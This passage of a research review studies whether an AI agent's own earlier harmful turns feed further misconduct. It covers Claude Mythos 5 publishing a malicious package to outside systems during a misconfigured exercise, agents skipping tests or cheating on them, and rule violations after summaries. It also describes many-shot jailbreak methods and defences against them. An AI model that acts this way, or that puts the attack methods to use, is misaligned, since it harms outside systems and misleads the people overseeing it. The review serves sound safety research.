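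Sometimes the user's influence and the model's earlier output are hard to separate. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. The model's own words carried over into later transcripts only because the user chose to keep them.

*DelusionEval* comes closer to measuring causes because it varied how much of a conversation the model could see. It took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs and had newer models reply at each point. When the models could also see the 350 messages before a stretch, their rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

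Adding messages lengthened the context and put more of the user's distress and more of the old chatbot's replies into it. To separate some of these effects, Moore and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one term for the number of added messages and another for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. With earlier behaviour held constant, each 100 added messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or companionable ones by about 6. The rates of flattery and of helping with harm showed no clear change. The chatbot's earlier bad replies therefore can't fully explain the increases. The rest may come from the context's length, the user's messages or both, because the two grew together and the study had no neutral filler to separate them.

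The replays also can't show whether a model's own replies make its later behaviour more delusional. Each new reply was scored and then discarded, and the next prompt used the original log. The models were therefore mostly continuing a history that GPT-4o had written, and their behaviour varied widely. Delusional behaviours appeared at a rate of 16% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20.

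### Claude's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's assessment is the most informative of these records, because the company could rerun the transcripts. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated target and find a secret. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It succeeded around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems installed the package. No user spoke during the runs, so pressure from a persistent user can't explain the behaviour.

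The task explains much of this behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise because the company's name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which Mythos 5 started every run with a clean transcript and took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of them. An unreleased model turned to outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task, it used the command every time, within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

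Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions mainly because it had already started. Near points where the model took such actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

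The result is consistent with the model's own harmful actions making further harm more likely. But a reminder might also become less effective after any three turns, even harmless ones, much as OpenAI's models stopped following instructions in long runs. A version with harmless turns in between would distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report one. Anthropic also acknowledges that misbehaviour in its reruns may partly continue harm already in the transcript.

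The model's context clearly affected how it read new evidence. When Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Its own repeated claims that everything was simulated may have caused this, but the original instructions, which said there was no internet access, also gave it a reason to think so throughout. Removing the model's claims from the transcript but keeping the instructions would help show which mattered more.

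Anthropic's comparison of nine models is the most directly relevant to authorship. The researchers had each model take the next turn in three of the transcripts, just before the original model had acted harmfully. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed only 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine. In the unreleased model's transcript, Mythos 5 declined 38% of the time, while the unreleased model almost never did. Each of these two models was therefore more likely to continue its own harmful run than the other's. A difference in general recklessness can't easily explain this, because the more reckless model should have declined less often in both transcripts.

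Self-written histories may therefore influence a model's behavior more than inserted ones do. But Anthropic chose these points because the original model went on to cause harm there, so they are likely to be situations where that model was particularly prone to causing harm. Testing all the models at randomly chosen points in each other's runs would reduce this bias.

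## The feedback loop and the size of the context window

Even if a model's own harmful turns make further ones more likely, the effect may be small. Misconduct can sustain itself only if each harmful turn causes, on average, at least one more. That average depends on how much a harmful turn raises the risk at later turns and how many later turns it affects. The context window limits the number of turns affected, because a harmful turn can condition the model only while it is still in the input. The calculations below use made-up values to show how these quantities interact.

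### How many harmful turns could accumulate

After 128 harmful examples, Claude 2.0 complied with between 29% and 65% of harmful requests, depending on the topic. An agent that produces one harmful turn per 1,000 would need about 128,000 turns to accumulate 128 harmful ones by accident. At 500 tokens a turn, that is 64 million tokens, which is 64 times the million-token window of the latest Claude models and also exceeds the 10-million-token window that Anil and colleagues cite as the longest at the time.

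The table shows the average number of harmful turns in a full window if they have no effect on one another:

| Base rate | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 2 | 20 |
| 1% | 3 | 20 | 200 |
| 10% | 26 | 200 | 2,000 |

Running the agent for longer doesn't raise these numbers once the window is full, because old turns drop out as new ones arrive. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, can exceed 20 million tokens. At 500 tokens a turn and one harmful turn per 1,000, such a run would contain 40 harmful turns, but a million-token window would hold only about two at a time.

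For a million-token context to accumulate 128 harmful turns without feedback, the base rate of harmful turns would have to be 6.4%. GPT-5 cheated far more often than that on some impossible coding tasks, but the contradictory tests in those tasks already explain most of the cheating. In ordinary work, accidental conditioning requires either feedback or a model whose behaviour changes after very few harmful turns. Some models did change their behaviour after one to three unsafe actions. If harmful turns arise independently and a full window contains two on average, 86% of full windows contain at least one and 32% contain at least three. A long session could therefore condition such a model without feedback.

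### When the loop runs away

Let $\mu$ be the base rate. Suppose that each harmful turn adds $\delta$ to the chance of harm at each of the next $W$ turns, where $W$ is the number of turns that fit in the window, and then drops out. The average number of further harmful turns that it directly causes is the branching ratio:

$$R = \delta W$$

Each of those causes $R$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, a harmful turn that arises at the base rate leads to $1 + R + R^2 + \dots = 1/(1-R)$ harmful turns in total, counting itself. The long-run rate is therefore

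$$\frac{\mu}{1-R}.$$

With $\mu = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.001$ and 500 tokens a turn, the window's size makes this much difference:

| Window in tokens | Turns in the window ($W$) | Branching ratio ($R$) | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 256 | 0.26 | 0.013% |
| 250,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 450,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 1 | climbs until it saturates |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 2 | climbs until it saturates |

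A window of 500 turns doubles the base rate, and a window of 900 turns raises it tenfold. With a window of 1,000 turns or more, the rate has no stable level below saturation. An agent could therefore seem stable in tests and become unstable when its developer enlarges the window, even though the model reacts to each harmful turn as before.

The climb can be extremely slow, however. With a 1,000-turn window, the average rate rises by only about 0.02 percentage points per 1,000 turns, so it would take roughly 500,000 turns to reach 10%. With a 2,000-turn window, it would take about 8,000 turns, or 4 million tokens. Sessions would also differ widely. Because the base rate is so low, about 45% of them would reach turn 8,000 without a harmful turn. When a harmful turn did occur, the chain of further ones would die out by chance about a fifth of the time.

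The coding agent's 400-step task is too short for the feedback loop to run away. On average, 100 such tasks would contain four harmful turns without feedback and about five with it. A larger window wouldn't change that, since all 400 turns already fit. Short tasks are therefore a poor test of whether a loop would run away in a session of 10,000 turns.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

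Until the context window fills, the number of harmful turns that feedback adds grows with the square of the session's length. Over $T$ turns, it is about $\mu\delta T^2/2$, because each turn has on average $T/2$ later turns to influence.

Ross and Bagnell found a similar pattern in 2010 in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the learner sees only situations the expert got into. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in such situations. A mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the learner doesn't know what to do. In the worst case, it then gets every later step wrong, and the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, compared with about $\varepsilon T$ if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and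 400 steps, this is 8 mistakes instead of 0.04.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. It also proves that in the worst case, letting the learner consult the expert during training doesn't help.

The theory applies, at least formally, to language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats ordinary next-token training as behaviour cloning, with each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. A transcript in which the assistant has already disabled tests is unfamiliar to the model in a similar way.

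The worst case would mean that the coding agent did something harmful at every step after skipping one test, which is much too pessimistic. Models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they continue from their own outputs, including bad ones, and can learn to recover. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers proposed this remedy in 2015 for exposure bias, the same problem at the level of single tokens.

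### Fading and recovery

The branching model is a simple case of a Hawkes process, in which one event can trigger a series of similar events. According to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), Alan Hawkes introduced these processes in 1971. In a common version, the influence of each event fades with time. If harmful turns have occurred at turns $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the chance of harm at turn $t$ is

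$$p(t) = \mu + \sum_i \delta e^{-\gamma (t - t_i)},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast the influence fades. In a long window, the branching ratio is then about $\delta/\gamma$, which doesn't depend on $W$. If $\delta$ is 0.001 and the influence halves every 50 turns, $R$ is only 0.07. Enlarging the window from 500 turns to 2,000 would make almost no difference.

In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmful examples at the start of the conversation had about the same reduced influence as those in the middle. This looks more like a quick drop to a lower level than steady fading. If influence stays at that lower level until the turn leaves the window, $R$ still grows with the window, but more slowly.

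*HawkesLLM* (2026) fits a Hawkes process to simulations in which language-model agents write text, to estimate how much one agent's activity raises another's later activity. With several agents, a matrix replaces the single branching ratio, and the process is stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1. The events in these simulations are ordinary activity, but the same method could be applied to several kinds of misconduct, for instance to see whether disabled tests lead to false reports and false reports to more disabled tests.

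A harmful turn may also lose its influence because the agent corrects the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a model in which an agent is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of agents survive 100 steps. If a contaminated agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

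Recovery has an even larger effect in the branching model. If the agent has a chance $r$ of undoing a harmful turn's influence at each later turn, that influence lasts $1/r$ turns on average, and the branching ratio $R$ in a long window is about $\delta/r$. With $\delta = 0.001$, a 1% chance of recovery per turn reduces $R$ to about 0.1.

How often agents recover is less clear. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the error. But most runs in which the agents recovered fully would have succeeded, so they wouldn't be in this sample. In Song and Cai (2026, *World Model Science*), agents in a simulated household quickly gave up mistaken beliefs, but they often gave up correct ones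 too.

### If the share matters instead

So far, each harmful turn has had the same effect however much honest work surrounded it. Suppose instead that the model responds to the share of harmful turns in its window. If $k$ of the last $W$ turns were harmful, the chance that the next one is harmful is

$$p = \mu + \beta\,\frac{k}{W}.$$

Each harmful turn now adds $\beta/W$ to the chance of harm at each of the next $W$ turns, so the branching ratio is $\beta$. A larger window keeps the harmful turn in context for longer but dilutes its effect by the same factor. With $\beta = 0.9$, the long-run rate is ten times the base rate whether the window holds 500 turns or 2,000. The feedback also can't run away in this version. If every turn in the window were harmful, $p$ would be $\mu + \beta$, and a probability can't exceed 1, so $\beta$ must stay below 1.

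The two versions also differ on when a harmful turn is most dangerous. Timing makes no difference if the number of harmful turns matters, as long as the turn stays in the window. But if their share of the transcript matters, disabling a test at step 3 is much worse than disabling one at step 400, because that turn makes up a third of the transcript so far instead of 0.25%.

Mathematicians study this kind of reinforcement with a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of black and white balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Suppose the urn starts with one black ball, representing harm, and 999 white ones. However long the process runs, the average share of black balls across many urns stays at 0.1%. But each urn settles at its own share, and about 5% of urns end up above 0.3%. The earlier calculation for exact inference gave the same pattern.

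The outcome changes if the reinforcement isn't proportional. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) explains that the colours even out when reinforcement is weaker than proportional, and one colour takes over when it is stronger. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes the same contrast in a recommendation system, where strong reinforcement eventually confines a user's clicks to one item. The paper also connects urns with document-generating models, but not with misconduct.

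For the coding agent, stronger-than-proportional reinforcement would mean that doubling the ratio of harmful to harmless turns more than doubles the odds of another harmful turn. There could then be a tipping point below which sessions return to mostly honest work and above which they get steadily worse.

### Which experiments separate number from share

The main experiments of Anil and colleagues contradict a pure share model, at least for deliberate attacks, because the rate of harmful answers rose steeply with the number of harmful examples while their share stayed at 100%. The arithmetic experiments of Sinha and colleagues can't separate the effect of share from that of number, because the history always had the same length, so doubling the share of wrong totals also doubled their number.

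Zhang and colleagues varied both. In one test, they spread harmful and harmless text examples over the earlier turns of a conversation with Qwen3-VL-8B and measured how often the final attack succeeded:

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24% |
| 2 | 0 | 29% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 0 | 47% |

The number of harmful examples and their share of the context both seem to matter here, but the number matters more. Cutting the harmful examples from four to two, with no harmless ones, lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points. Keeping four harmful examples and adding four harmless ones halved the share but lowered the rate by only 5 points.

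In Dai and Patel's fitted equation, harmless examples diluted the effect of harmful ones slowly, even in Gemma, where the dilution was strongest. If the equation held far beyond the 128 examples tested, adding 2,000 harmless turns would cut Gemma's odds of compliance to about a fifth of their starting value. If the context began with only eight harmful examples, those turns would reduce the harmful share from 100% to 0.4%, so the odds should fall much further in a model that responded only to that share.

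Their tests of earlier versions of OLMo complicate both models. After supervised fine-tuning, which trained OLMo only to imitate good replies, harmless examples of helpfulness made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained it to prefer better replies to worse ones. Ordinary helpful turns may therefore strengthen the loop in some models instead of diluting it.

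Harmful turns were much more common in all of these mixtures than in the coding agent's transcript, where three disabled tests in 400 steps make up 0.75% of the turns. A model that responds to the number of harmful turns when they are common could still ignore them when they are this rare.

### Feedback in real agent runs

The closest measurement of step-to-step feedback in agents is of unusual tool choices, which are mostly harmless. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. It defined a tool as canonical for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. The chance of a non-canonical call was 22.7 percentage points higher if the previous call was also non-canonical.

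If this influence lasts for only one call, the branching ratio is 0.227, and feedback makes non-canonical calls about 29% more common. If it lasted at full strength for five calls, the ratio would exceed 1. Lee considers the process self-reinforcing. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out some other causes, but others remain possible. One decision to use an unusual tool may require several calls in a row. An agent may also try unusual tools because its run is already going badly, which would fit Lee's finding that successful and failed runs used similar tools through the first half.

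Song and Cai found that errors in simulated customer service for an online shop came in longer bursts than if each step had failed independently. A model in which the agent switches between a good state and a bad one explained more of this pattern. On controlled puzzles, the largest burst grew with task length. These results are compatible with feedback, but Song and Cai count a step as an error whenever the agent's picture of the task is wrong, so one uncorrected mistake can produce a long burst by itself. In the customer-service runs, task difficulty also predicted later errors about as well as early signs of trouble did.

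Every model tested on Vending-Bench had runs that broke down, but Wang, Wen and colleagues note that the breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up. A full window is therefore an unlikely cause. A feedback loop remains possible, because it could start long before the window is full.

For harmful turns that an agent wrote itself, $\delta$ and how long it lasts are still unknown. The example's $\delta$ of 0.001 would be hard to detect, though it is large enough to cause runaway feedback in a million-token window. Researchers who branched a real run and looked only at the next turn would need roughly 9,400 continuations of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.11%. If the effect lasts for 100 turns, they could instead follow about 94 continuations of each copy for 100 turns, which would also show how quickly the effect fades.

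## What weakens the effect

In the branching model, a remedy can reduce the base rate $\mu$ of harmful turns, the extra risk $\delta$ that each one adds, or the time each one stays in the context. Training, prompts, reasoning and changes to a model's activations mainly affect $\mu$ and $\delta$, while context management affects the time. Researchers have tested most of these remedies against deliberate attacks, so their value against a model's own harmful turns is partly inferred.

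### Training

Anil and colleagues looked for training that would lower the slope of the power law or raise its floor $K$. Ordinary training did neither, so they trained on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they paired attacks of up to ten examples with harmless replies, then tested with up to 30 examples. In the reinforcement learning version, a smaller Claude 2.0 model answered attacks of up to ten examples, and a second model penalised harmful replies. Both versions raised the intercept and left the slope about the same.

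A higher intercept protects better against accidental conditioning than against an attack. An attacker can add as many harmful examples as they like, but an agent accumulates them only at the rate it produces them itself, and the training that raises the intercept also lowers that rate. However, the intercept can come down again. Anil and colleagues found that their attack needed fewer examples when combined with another jailbreak, and a user who tells a coding agent to carry on as before may unintentionally have a similar effect.

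Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used about 4,000 training examples, some of them ordinary conversations and number puzzles. In the others, the assistant gave between 8 and 65 harmful or insulting replies and then recovered, by refusing the next harmful request or answering the next question politely. They trained the model only on the recovery. Half of these attacks used the real tokens that mark the assistant's turns, and half used made-up labels, which is all an attacker has left if the host strips the real tokens from user input. After the longest attacks, these shares of replies were inappropriate:

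| Examples of | Original model | Original model, made-up labels | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% |

Stripping the tokens can't help the coding agent, because the software needs them to record the agent's turns. But the training could help, because it teaches a model to behave well right after several turns in which it appears to have misbehaved.

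The slope on the insult data went from −0.013 to 0.001, and on two of the harmful sets, more examples made a harmful answer slightly less likely. The first harmful set still had a slope of −0.011. From this, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the length they tested.

The training seems to have had few side effects. On 200 harmless requests that look harmful, the trained model refused less often than the original, and it refused at least as many of 200 toxic ones. It learned a new task from examples as well as the original did. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 compared with the original's 7.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The one clear loss was in long, friendly conversations. Two judge models compared replies and rated the original model's reply better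 in 52% to 59% of cases and the trained model's better in 18% to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

They credit the flatter slope to the made-up labels in their training data. Without those labels, the model didn't generalise beyond that data. At least three other differences could matter. Their training attacks were as long as their test attacks, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on ten examples and tested on up to 30. Their model was small, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes to begin with. Anil and colleagues also judged the targeted training by negative log-likelihood, which can fall without any rise in harmful answers, so the slope that Anil and colleagues failed to remove may overstate the remaining danger.

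Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope even more with a variant that also trained the model to predict the bad replies inside the attack. They hoped the model would learn to tell a fake assistant from the real one. The tests looked good, but they thought it too likely that the model was learning to misbehave, so they did not pursue the variant.

Developers' training against the effect has had mixed results. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, yet the original model in the table is a Llama 3.1 model. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, resisted Rodríguez Salgado's harmful histories until the prompt demanded consistency. With that demand in place, a second harmful action made it much more likely to choose another. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have a high intercept that an instruction can lower, rather than a flat slope, but there are too few data points to be sure.

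None of this training used harmful turns that the model itself had produced. Wu and colleagues propose adding them, but haven't tried it, so that an agent learns to notice that it has gone wrong, stop, and return to authorised work. They also want separate tests of whether an agent rejects a bad plan from elsewhere and whether it abandons one it has already adopted.

### Warnings and reminders

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on requests about deception, with 205 harmful examples in the prompt. Putting examples of refusals at the start cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. Putting a written warning about jailbreaks both before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. The smaller drop may not be a real effect, since what seems to be the same attack succeeded 73% of the time in their main experiment, 12 points above the 61% measured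 here. They didn't measure whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Position may explain much of the difference. In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmful examples had the most influence when they came just before the request, and the same could be true of text that opposes them. The refusals came before all 205 harmful examples, while part of the warning came after them.

A later defence relies entirely on where an example is placed. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a single example of a refusal after the final request. They report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot and other multi-turn attacks on open and proprietary models, without harming ordinary performance.

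Their explanation starts from the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a harmful request after one harmful example produced activations like those of other harmful requests. After 16 examples, the activations for the same request looked like those of a harmless one. Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples has an effect similar to a small amount of training on them, and that the refusal pushes the other way:

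$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

Here $\Delta Z(x)$ is the total shift in the activations for the request $x$, and the two terms on the right are the shifts due to the harmful examples and to the refusal. The equation can't be literally true of this defence. These models process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the activations at the request, only those at later positions, such as where the reply begins. The defence may work for the simpler reason that the most recent example is a refusal.

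A warning about jailbreaks is a poor fit for the coding agent. It suggests that the earlier dialogue is a trick, which is false when the agent wrote it, and an agent that believed the warning might deny responsibility for skipping the test instead of restoring it. A reminder of the actual rule fits better. The closest test of such a reminder on a model's own harmful run is Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 about which systems were in scope, which lost much of its effect within three turns.

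Reminders also help before anything has gone wrong. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely in a long context when the safety rule was explicit. The rate was 12.4 percentage points lower when the model had to retrieve the rule from the long history, and nearly all of the difference came from unsafe actions rather than unfinished tasks. A comparison with the same gap in short contexts showed that long histories made an earlier rule harder to apply.

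Software that runs an agent for hundreds of steps should probably repeat the important rules just before risky actions, rather than state them once at the start. Even then, a reminder doesn't always outweigh the earlier behavior in the transcript. Telling Gumaan's small models not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference, and Vaid's agents cheated despite an explicit ban.

### Longer reasoning

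In the many-shot tests by Zaremba and colleagues, longer reasoning clearly helped on mathematics problems but not on ambiguous harmful requests. In their tests with human attackers, more reasoning made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

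Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to behave safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its context, such as instructions and data. Rules must also exist for the case at hand, and the model must know them and apply them correctly. Longer reasoning helped only with applying the rules. In the mathematics tests, the prompt marked off the bad examples and told the model to ignore them, so the other conditions were already largely met. The agent's skipped test is not marked off this way, and it sits in the part of the transcript that the agent normally relies on. The rule may also be unclear if nobody has told the agent when it may skip a test.

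Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the setting. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes models less robust if attackers can access the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra computation helps most in models that are already robust, because they can recognise an attacked input as similar to something they trained on. If that holds for harmful histories, reasoning would add to the recovery training described above but couldn't replace it.

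An attacker can also get a model to reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 bad examples with a prompt designed to shorten the reasoning, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this combination than o1-preview. Something similar could happen without an attacker, since Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning step by step when their earlier turns contained no reasoning. Unusually short reasoning is at least easy for a monitor to detect.

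Thinking has protected models against their own wrong totals, but no experiment has yet shown that it protects them against a harmful history. A fair test would rerun the same harmful transcripts at several reasoning levels, both with and without the earlier reasoning.

### Limiting drift in the activations

Another approach changes the model's internal state while it runs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its trained character at any moment.

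To see when models drift from that character, the researchers ran conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. Models drifted far in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but only slightly in coding and writing. The user's latest message predicted much of a model's position on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from its previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

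In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen 3 32B to act as a dealer in inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, even though its earlier harmful replies were still in the context. This is some evidence that a slide into harmful behavior doesn't sustain itself, at least along the axis measured.

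The remedy, activation capping, sets a limit on drift. If $h$ is the model's activation vector, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the limit, the software replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. Suppose the limit is 5. A position of 7 stays as it is, and a position of 3 moves up to 5. The software therefore leaves the model alone while it is in character. The researchers applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

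Capping cut harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, these jailbreaks succeed 65% to 89% of the time across the three models without the cap, so a cut of this size would still leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose which layers to cap, and the limit, by their results on these same tests, so the figures probably make capping look somewhat better than it is.

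They then replayed harmful conversations with the same user messages and the cap in place, and the model no longer encouraged delusions or isolation. The capped model wrote its own replies from the start, so this shows that capping can keep harmful turns out of a transcript. Showing that it weakens the effect of harmful turns already there would require switching it on partway through a conversation.

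This cap may do little for the coding agent, because models stay in the assistant character while coding, and an agent can skip a test while still acting like an ordinary assistant. A cap along a direction for dishonesty might be more relevant. The three models were small by 2026 standards and used no reasoning. Only someone who runs the model can apply the method.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering with directions related to authorship and to the user and assistant roles, at many layers and strengths, but every version either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted normal processing. Still, interventions on activations may hold up better than prompts as the context grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested this by inserting text from old books between a protective system prompt and an attack. The prompt worked about as well as the interventions when the inserted text was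 short, but it weakened as the text got longer, while interventions that acted at every token did not. The study also found that similar interventions built from unrelated control text made the model easier to attack, so such interventions need careful testing.

### Dropping, summarising and rolling back

The remaining option is to remove the harmful turn from the context. In the previous section's example, with $\delta = 0.001$ and a window of 2,000 turns, the branching ratio was 2. If the software instead summarised the transcript every 200 turns and the summaries contained no trace of the misconduct, a harmful turn would stay in context for about 100 turns on average, and the ratio would fall to 0.1.

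Deleting old turns can remove information the agent still needs. Li and colleagues found that models scored lower on ordinary coding tasks when their earlier replies were removed. Summaries keep more of the useful content, but they can lose the rules. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. With the full history in context, no model broke it. After a summary replaced the history, they broke it in 30% of cases, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

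The missing rule caused the violations, which occurred in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where it survived. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs after its own summaries, but in 53% after DeepSeek's. Violations increased far more for rules specific to one organisation than for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. A ban on skipping tests is probably closer to an organisation-specific rule.

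Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found the same pattern in simulated office and engineering work. The agent never took an unauthorised action when a summary kept the limits on what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so this figure doesn't measure how often real summaries omit them.

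Chen brought violations back to zero by copying the rules back in after every summary, which took about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message didn't need to be copied back in, because the software doesn't summarise that message.

Neither study included an earlier violation, so neither shows what happens when a summary keeps a bad precedent. The worst summary for the coding agent would drop the ban on skipping tests and keep a line such as "skipped one flaky test; suite passes". The agent would then have an example of the shortcut, a false excuse for it and no rule against it. But in Vaid's experiment, notes written by an agent that had seen an accepted cheat passed on little of the tendency to cheat.

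Restarting with an empty context removes the precedent completely, but it doesn't remove causes outside the context. Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs that began with a clean transcript, and Gumaan's agent repeated its failed calls more often once the software had deleted them. If the agent left a skipped test in the files at step 40, a restarted agent will inherit it without knowing how it got there.

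Rolling back goes further and restores both the transcript and the files to their state before the harmful turn. The agent then retries step 40. This works only if someone detects the harmful turn, and repeated attempts can favour misconduct that is harder to detect. Suppose the agent repairs the code honestly 50% of the time, openly skips the test 40% of the time, and hides a special case for the test in the code 10% of the time. If the software rolls back every open skip until the agent does something else, the hidden special case ends up in 17% of the final results instead of 10%.

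Some actions can't be rolled back. Restoring the transcript wouldn't have removed Mythos 5's malicious package from the 15 systems that installed it. It would also have erased the agent's record of what it had done, which it would need to warn anyone or help with the repair. The coding agent would have the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a user asked which tests it had changed.

A compromise is to replace the harmful turn with a short factual note saying, for example, that the agent skipped this test at step 40, that the rules forbid this, and that the software has restored the test. Liu and colleagues found that bad advice usually influenced a Gemini model less when presented as a document than when presented as the assistant's own earlier answers, which suggests that such a note would be a weaker example than the original turn. The note should leave out the command itself, since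 many of Vaid's agents copied a working cheat even after seeing that an audit had rejected it. The full record can go in a log outside the agent's context and control, as Wu and colleagues recommend for a monitor's logs.

They also recommend that an agent resuming earlier work check each consequential action against its current permissions instead of treating the plan in its history as approved. Neither this check nor the factual note has been tested on agents with harmful turns of their own. The branching experiment could include both. One copy of the transcript would contain the original harmful turn, another would contain the note, and a third would have no trace of the turn. The experiment could measure how often the agent misbehaves again and whether it reports the first incident when asked.
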